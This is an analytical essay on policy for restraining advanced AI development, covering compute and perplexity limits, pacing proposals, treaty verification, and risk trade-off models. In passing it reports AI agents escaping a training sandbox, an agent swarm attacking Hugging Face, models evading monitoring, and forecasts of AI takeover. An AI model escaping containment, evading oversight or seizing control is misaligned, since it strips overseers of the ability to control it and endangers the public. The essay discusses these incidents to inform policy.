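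Active loss of control varies more in severity. The known incidents were recoverable, and the victims responded much as the theory of adaptation recommends, by fixing the vulnerabilities, replacing the exposed credentials and publishing what they had learned. If the damage could not be undone, the calculation with 50 attempts would apply, and prevention would have to succeed almost every time. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation is especially hard when a danger left unchecked even briefly can do permanent damage. Defenders could then learn only from smaller failures that happened first and were similar enough to the large one to be informative.

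## Restraining AI development

If people are unlikely to adapt to a dangerous capability, it may be better for developers never to create it, or at least to wait until people can handle it. Proposals for restraint range from tests before release to a worldwide ban. Some of the most prominent come from the heads of companies that the restrictions would apply to.

### Four tasks

Restraint on AI development requires four things. The limit must be defined precisely enough for a developer to know when it is about to cross it. Someone must be able to detect violations. The penalty must outweigh the gain from cheating, which is hard to achieve when a violator could gain a lead in AI. The rule must also state when the limit ends or changes. Otherwise developers cannot tell what safety work would earn them permission to continue, and a pause is hard to distinguish from a permanent ban.

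### Blocking releases

The mildest current proposal would regulate the release of AI models but not their development. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced models to aeroplanes, which need a regulator's approval before they enter service. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If they revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. The requirement would have no end date, but a model that passed could go on sale.

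Amodei opposed rules this specific in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew which tests would matter. Anthropic had found that a fixed list of requirements for future models tends to go wrong. Items that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Legislatures cannot revise such a list as quickly as a company can.

This plan is fairly easy to monitor and enforce, because nobody can sell a model to the public in secret. But it restricts only deployment, and Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objects that governments must instead restrict the development of powerful AI, and do so globally. The Hugging Face attack supports this objection, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Amodei himself expects that governments may need stronger measures if AI comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than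 aeroplanes.

### Computing power as a yardstick

Regulators need to know which models a rule covers before anyone has tested them. Most go by the computing power used in training, or "compute", counted in arithmetic operations. California's transparency law for advanced AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk.

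Compute is easier to restrict than ideas or data, which anyone can copy, because it requires physical chips. The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 of these chips just over three months and use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can find a building that holds that many chips and count them. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only source of the machines that print them.

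A compute threshold becomes less effective over time because better algorithms do more with the same hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth of that, or 1.25 × 10^25, in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover it. To keep covering the same capabilities, the regulator would have to cut the threshold eightfold every two years, and each cut would bring in smaller developers.

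The estimate is rough. Epoch's range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which means compute needs fall by a factor of 3 to 28 over two years. The estimate also covers a period that ended in 2023, before AI did much of the research. If compute needs now halve every four months, they will fall 64-fold in two years.

### Coordinated pacing

By September, Amodei no longer thought that testing finished models was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve AI more slowly, because AI increasingly helps build its successors and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Hugging Face incident also changed his mind. He fears that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

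He says he did not support a pause in 2023, when many researchers called for one, because models were then too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone effectively. Trying to learn about dangerous AI from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can misbehave in instructive ways, and he thinks one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a fair answer to people who ask what a slowdown would be for, but it also means that the best time to study a dangerous system is shortly before the risk of doing so becomes too great.

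The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as what it sells. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. The governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

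Detection is the best-developed part of restraining AI development. Bank supervisors already work inside the institutions they oversee, and an AI evaluator working alongside a company's engineers can see a training run that a release test would miss. Permanent evaluators would depend less on a company's terms than METR did in its six days at OpenAI, but until the law requires companies to admit them, access remains at the company's discretion. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Anthropic's promise to admit them does not slow its own training runs.

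The other tasks are less complete. In the September plan, Amodei gives no unit for the rate of progress. He also notes that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle when rival companies agree to hold back their products. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would add a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without needing people. Amodei still considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable.

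### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That gives a reason for setting the limit and for changing it later, but Altman and Brockman do not specify where it should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

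They suggest using perplexity for the measurement, as their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

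A limit on perplexity avoids one of the problems with a limit on compute. If a company finds a way to train an equally good predictor with half the chips, its compute falls but its perplexity does not change, so the perplexity limit still applies. A METR employee, speaking personally, prefers perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

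But perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks such as writing working code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, makes this his main objection. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he compares OpenAI's own models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), give the figures:

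| Model | Pretraining loss | Combined capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit set near GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved by late 2025.

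Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure, because changes to training can worsen a model's perplexity without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any text with a Z in it, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Perplexity is also hard to compare between honest companies, because they cut text into different pieces before training, and longer pieces are harder to predict.

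His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents, and the trouble at OpenAI began with an impossible task. This is the most serious of the three objections because, if it is correct, the limit could make AI more dangerous at a given level of ability.

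Such a limit might slow AI progress by about half. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take 23 months under a cap (12 ÷ 0.52), with a plausible range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov is not sure that it would hold, especially if companies put all their effort into the other stages of training.

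Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but METR has found that some of them are becoming harder to take. Larsen and colleagues would accept even a simple perplexity limit if a reasonable third party ran it, because companies could add to the rule once it existed. I would rather have a crude limit with an outside judge than a refined one that each company applies to itself, but nobody has offered either yet.

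### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's researchers want to stop development well short of superintelligence. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about three times what GPT-3 took in 2020, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing AI systems.

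A run of 10^24 operations, the draft's limit, would take 1,000 H100 chips about a month, so a violator could do it in a building smaller than a warehouse. The draft therefore requires monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 such chips. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the limit. Better algorithms would weaken this rule, as they would any limit on compute. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the limit in about four and a half years. MIRI therefore proposes banning research that leads towards superintelligence as well as large training runs.

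That makes the draft more complete than the companies' plans, but also much more intrusive. Inspectors can count chips, but policing research would require them to monitor what scientists work on, with help from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions, and MIRI accepts that stopping a determined outsider might take force. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. This is more a goal than a test, so governments could argue for decades about whether it had been met. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

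### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

The bill forbids more than the other proposals, but on its own it would bind only people and companies subject to US law. Defining the precursors is the hardest part. A list that is too narrow would miss the dangerous system, while a broad one would cover products already on sale. The magazine *Reason* argues that the bill would criminalise today's AI. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban is close to Amodei's speed limit, although Casar and Amodei disagree on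 nearly every related question.

### Three earlier cases

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with graded safety precautions, which the US National Institutes of Health soon made a condition of its funding. The restraint held because it covered a short list of experiments, few laboratories could do them, and everyone knew when it would be reconsidered. There was also little money at stake, since Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was not founded until 1976.

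After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned human cloning, and no one has produced a confirmed case. But few people wanted a cloned child, and anyone who tried to produce one would face almost certain disgrace and risk many failed pregnancies, since Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts. Editing an embryo's genes is easier. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twins had been born from embryos he had edited. He went to prison, but the authorities had not detected the experiment in time to stop it.

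Nuclear weapons are a closer match, because states badly wanted them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, yet only nine do today. Making the material for a bomb takes large, unusual factories. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from the treaty's inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

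The treaty also did little to restrain the countries that were ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries then built tens of thousands of warheads. Limits on AI would have to bind the leading countries first, which was the hardest part of nuclear diplomacy.

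### A rival who does not stop

The usual objection to restraint is that China would carry on. A simple model helps to separate greed from fear. Two countries each decide whether to race for superintelligence. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, and if they both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race also carries some risk of losing control of AI, which would cost each country 100. These are one country's average results:

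| Risk of losing control | This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −15 |
| 5% | Race | +5 | −5 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −30 |
| 20% | Race | −10 | −20 |

At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries would be tempted to break an agreement. Above 10%, a country would only hurt itself by breaking an agreement that its rival kept, but if the rival is racing, racing is still the better choice. Even governments that both fear AI therefore need proof that the other has stopped. In the model, a second racer adds no danger. If competition makes both countries careless, the case for holding back is stronger.

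Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about three months behind the best closed models. If US companies went at half speed and Chinese companies did not slow down, a three-month US lead would be gone in six months. This is a strong argument against a long slowdown by one country alone. The US lead may be longer than three months, since US companies have models they have not released, and Chinese companies might also slow down if they had less American work to learn from.

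China has less AI hardware than the United States. In a sample of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI studied in early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the US ban on exporting advanced chips, not money. Amodei wants to tighten export controls while seeking an agreement with China, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that they give the United States room for reasonable precautions. The controls gain time without China's consent, but they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which inspectors would later have to monitor. They also give China a reason to suspect that pacing is a way of keeping it behind.

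The evidence on China's willingness to limit AI development is mixed. Since 2023 it has required companies to register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public, so it can and will delay its own companies' releases, mainly to control political content. In 2024 its president, Xi Jinping, agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Amodei, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents around a state visit in September 2026. None of this commits China to limiting development, and the United States has made no such commitment either, so nobody has tested whether China would accept a limit that bound both.

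### Secret projects

A treaty needs a way to catch members who cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and ran a huge secret weapons programme for years afterwards.

For AI, verification would begin at the chip factories, where inspectors could record each chip and later check that it was where its owner claimed. They would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the saved copies.

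Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If a country secretly used 10,000 of its million registered chips for a banned run, a random check of 500 would find at least one of them 99% of the time. The check would miss chips that were never registered, such as those bought before the treaty or made in a hidden factory. To find those, inspectors would have to rely on electricity use, satellite images and informers. Large projects are hard to hide from all three, but as algorithms improve, banned projects can be smaller and therefore easier to hide.

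### Catching up after a pause

If a limit stops companies from training larger models but they keep looking for better methods, they build up a stock of unused improvements, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Progress could be very fast once the limit ends or someone breaks it. In the meantime, a thief could take the methods to a country with no limit.

If a limit lasted a year and research continued at half its usual pace, companies would end the year with six months' worth of unused improvements, and they might apply all of them within a month. AI would still be about six months behind where it would have been, but testers would face six months of change at once. Larsen and colleagues reply that a temporary overhang like this is harmful only if the rush afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. Governments could also raise the limit in small steps, or restrict research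 on methods as well as large training runs. The small steps seem much more practical, since a rule about what researchers may discover is hard to enforce.

### Concentrated power and lost benefits

A limit also gives power to whoever sets it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A company that is ahead when everyone slows down has a good chance of staying ahead. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman has warned about AI power in too few hands. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that one benefit of competition is protection against such concentration.

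An unrestrained race would not solve this, because if AI speeds up its own development, the leader may pull away from everyone else. Karpf himself calls the present race a recipe for the worst outcomes. He objects to who decides, and a limit set by law, with outside evaluators and courts that can overrule the regulator, would largely address that objection. A worldwide agreement would be harder to keep accountable, because people who disliked how its powers were used could not move to a country outside it.

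Delaying AI would also lead to more deaths if it postponed cures. Amodei's father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He argues that progress would still feel fast with pacing. Even under MIRI's much stricter draft, people would keep the AI they have now. Faster approval of good drugs could also make up for some of what patients would lose, since a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, by Amodei's figures.

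### Responses up to December 2026

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. California, New York and Illinois have gone further on transparency, with laws that Anthropic supported.

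Companies have mostly responded by giving outsiders more access and information. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. Both companies have also published their pretraining losses, which companies normally keep from competitors. In September, Altman also asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards.

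Actual slowdowns have been rarer. By OpenAI's account, one of its agents got out of a training sandbox in September, and the company responded by temporarily halting both training and tests of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". It now argues for shared rules so that the next company to pause does not have to do so alone.

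## Choosing between adaptation and restraint

Hardly anyone wants only adaptation or only restraint. In practice, people have to decide whether a particular limit on AI is worth its drawbacks, given how well they could cope without it. That depends on how likely an irrecoverable loss of control is, how much warning people would get, whether the limit would hold, and what they would give up by waiting.

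### The break-even condition

A delay in developing advanced AI is worth it if

fall in the probability of irrecoverable loss × size of the loss > benefits forgone + added risks of the delay

Suppose the loss would equal 1,000 years of the benefits people expect from advanced AI, and a five-year delay adds no risk of its own. The delay gives up five years of benefits, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of the loss by more than 5/1,000, or half a percentage point. A cut from 20% to 19% would be enough. But if the risk were only 0.3% to begin with, even removing it entirely would not justify the delay.

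The 1,000-year figure is as much a value judgement as a forecast. Someone who counts only people alive today, and expects them to live another 40 years on average, might put the loss at 40 years of benefits. The delay would then have to cut the probability by 12.5 percentage points.

Only irrecoverable losses of control belong on the left-hand side. If people had a 10% chance of losing control of AI but would regain it nine times out of ten, the relevant probability would be 1%. Adaptation can lower this probability by making recovery more likely, which leaves less risk for a delay to remove.

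A limit is less valuable if it might not hold. Suppose it would cut the probability by one point if it held, but has a 60% chance of collapsing at once. If it collapses, a less careful developer takes the lead, which raises the probability by half a point. The expected cut is then 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. The expected loss also falls, to two years of benefits, but justifying that loss takes a cut of 0.2 points, so the delay is no longer justified, although it would be well justified with full compliance.

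People could instead wait for a clear warning and delay only then. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI now in development would cause the 1,000-year loss, and that a five-year delay would remove the danger completely. Delaying now loses five years for certain. Waiting usually loses nothing, but if the AI is dangerous and no warning comes, people lose the full 1,000 years. With these numbers, waiting is better only if a usable warning would come in more than about 95% of the cases where the AI is dangerous.

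Today's tests may not be good enough for that, since METR was unsure whether Anthropic's models had already passed an early-warning threshold. The time to react could also be short. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long AI will take to go from matching people to being able to advance technology by a century in a single year. He gives a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years and a 25% chance that it will take less than two, which is about as long as a hospital might need to replace its old software.

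### Models of the trade-off

Economists and philosophers have built more detailed versions of this calculation. The acceptable risk of extinction in these versions ranges from almost zero to 97%, depending mostly on a few assumptions about what people value.

The economist Charles Jones considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds that it is best to keep using the AI until

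value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left-hand side is about 6. With a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10. People should therefore use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. With a yearly risk of 2%, the right-hand side is 5, so they should never start using it.

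How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on γ, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they already are. The ratio then reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people who are already comfortable have little to gain from getting richer. They should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

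Jones also works out the largest one-off risk of extinction that a society should accept in return for AI:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because avoiding death by disease and avoiding death by AI are the same kind of benefit. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth. Jones acknowledges that the calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would consider the first outcome worse, since it could leave no survivors to rebuild.

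In these models a society can use AI or refuse it, but it cannot wait for AI to become safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) adds that option. In one example, the risk of deploying a superintelligent system falls by a tenth each year, while other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the deployment risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. On these numbers, people should deploy the system once the risk is down to about 1%.

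Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar calculation but counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If the choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If it would add only 20 years to their lives, the limit falls to 33%.

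If they can wait, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, they should launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
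|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate rate. If safety work is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, people don't need to wait long.

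Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, people would launch when it reaches about 19%, compared with about 1% in Binder's example. The gap arises mainly because an individual's yearly chance of dying (2.5%) is 25 times Binder's figure for humanity (0.1%). Both calculations are sound, so the risk we should accept depends mostly on whether we are trying to save ourselves as individuals or humanity as a whole.

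In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Many of the results fit that reading, but Bostrom says they do not support any particular policy on their own. His analysis leaves out future generations, so readers who care about them have no reason to accept his numbers. He also admits that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. When he allows for some reluctance to gamble, the delays in his results get longer, but not dramatically.

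Even within one country, people have different interests in when advanced AI is launched, so no forecast of the danger can settle their disagreement over timing. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch, since they may not live to see a later one. Jones similarly finds that poor people gain more from growth and should accept more risk to get it.

The models are also easy to get wrong. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses, but later found that the code had returned answers that were only locally optimal. In the corrected results, pausing was optimal for some settings.

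In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much a society that is going to build AI anyway should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income every year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. For the United States, 1% is roughly $290 billion a year. OpenAI's promise of $1 billion for cyberdefence, the largest commitment of its kind described so far, is about a three-hundredth of that.

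### What the experts' numbers refer to

Surveys and forecasting panels disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but it was 10% among other researchers asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The second possibility is part of the first and cannot be more likely, so these answers depend partly on the wording.

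In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts debated such risks with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Months of debate did little to narrow their disagreement. Both groups gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Superforecasters gave the lower probability, which is a reason to give less weight to their low estimates of AI risk, though a mistake about mathematics does not show that they were wrong about extinction.

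Several researchers made much more alarming statements in autumn 2026. Paul Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three numbers in November that are easy to confuse (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026; Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave an estimate in an essay for *Time* (Irving, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who gave it as a colleague resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

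| Who | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (2022) | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| Median AI expert in the same tournament | 3% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| Median AI researcher (2023) | 5% or 10% | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of power, at any time |
| Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover within a year |
| Christiano | Near 50% | AI takeover within three years, if AI companies take no proactive steps |
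| Christiano | 1 in 3 | Within a year, superintelligence exists that is powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, with no date given |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |

An AI takeover need not kill everyone. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person opposing the US military. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, a weaker claim than the article's subheading that AI "will probably kill most of us". His one-in-three estimate is about what AI could do rather than what it will do.

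At the same lectures, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, calls both men's messages "chilling". But the two men appeared together because they share a concern, so their agreement adds little to the evidence.

In *Some of All Fears*, the writer Andrew Sharp (2026) calls fears of AI escaping human control vague and unfalsifiable. He notes that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, which now looks harmless, was too dangerous to release. He adds that launching a nuclear weapon takes several people, that banks keep backups disconnected from any network, and that making a biological weapon is very hard in practice. He doubts that people would be unable to respond if AI agents did escape.

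Sharp is right that the record of past warnings should lower our confidence in new ones. But survival so far neither refutes a 10% forecast nor confirms a 0.38% one, so the complaint about unfalsifiable claims applies to both sides. The safeguards he cites are better evidence because people can inspect and test them. But they were mostly built to stop human enemies and accidents, and he does not show that they would work against a far more capable AI.

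The break-even condition depends on the difference between the risk with a delay and the risk without one, which none of these forecasts provides. EconoTimes reports Christiano's estimate for a world in which companies do nothing, but not for one in which they act. Suppose a five-year delay would remove a tenth of the risk. With a loss of 1,000 years, the delay is worthwhile if the risk is above 5%. Hubinger's estimate of 10% is well above that threshold, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is far below it. These forecasts differ by a factor of about 26, while raising the loss from 40 years to 1,000 lowers the required cut in risk by a factor of 25. People's values can therefore matter about as much as their forecasts.

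### Precaution and robustness

When experts disagree this much, a government may not want to base its policy on any expert's estimate of the risk. One alternative is precaution, which means restricting a technology before anyone has proved it dangerous, because proof might come too late. Another is robustness, which means choosing policies that work tolerably well whoever turns out to be right.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is closer to robustness. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they do not put probabilities on their predictions, and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

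An invented example shows how far this approach can go. Suppose AI is either normal, with no risk of irrecoverable loss, or dangerous, with a 10% risk of losing 1,000 years of benefits. Strengthening infrastructure and running drills costs half a year of benefits and cuts the risk by a fifth. A five-year pause cuts it by half. These are the expected costs, in years of benefits:

| Policy | If AI is normal | If AI is dangerous |
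|---|---|---|
| Proceed without either | 0 | 100 |
| Strengthen defences | 0.5 | 80.5 |
| Pause for five years | 5 | 55 |
| Do both | 5.5 | 45.5 |

Strengthening defences is the robust choice, since it does little harm if AI is normal and helps if it is not. But it leaves most of the danger in place. Adding the pause loses another five years if AI is normal and saves 35 if it is dangerous, so the pause is worthwhile if the chance that AI is dangerous is above 12.5%. The government therefore still has to estimate that chance. Robustness is a good reason to start strengthening defences now, but it is not a way to tell whether they are enough.

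Restraint can also do permanent harm, which complicates the case for precaution. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If a world government with automated police is as hard to undo as a hostile AI, the principle of avoiding irrecoverable harm favours neither restraint nor adaptation. It is still a reason to prefer limits that have an end date and let courts overrule the regulator to limits that depend on open-ended emergency powers.

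### Whether the responses help each other

In the example, the pause saves 45 years if AI is dangerous and people have done nothing else, but only 35 if they have already strengthened their defences, because good adaptation leaves less risk for restraint to remove. Adaptation can instead make the pause more valuable if defenders use the extra time well. Suppose five more years of work would let them cut the remaining risk by half instead of a fifth. The loss when doing both then falls from 45.5 years to 30.5, and the pause saves 50. Restraint and adaptation therefore reinforce each other only if someone uses the delay to build defences. A government could guarantee this by funding the two together.

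Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this case. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that testing models before release could give defenders more time if it is done well. They object to limits meant to keep a capability from ever spreading. Adaptation in turn offers protection if a limit fails.

In politics, though, support for one response can weaken support for the other. A legislator who believes society can cope with anything has little reason to vote for an unpopular limit. Climate campaigners long worried about adaptation for the same reason. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that believing we can adapt to almost anything is "a kind of laziness". Governments now pay for both adaptation and emissions cuts, so the conflict need not last, but it probably delayed useful work on sea walls and drought.

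Restraint can also damage the openness that adaptation relies on. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a serious attempt to stop capabilities from spreading would lead to licences for new models, controls on open-weight models, and perhaps limits on researchers' travel. Tools that anyone could download helped computer security in the past, and volunteers cannot test a model they are not allowed to have. Kapoor and Narayanan also want supporters of such rules to say in advance where they would stop, because otherwise each new capability becomes a reason for more control.

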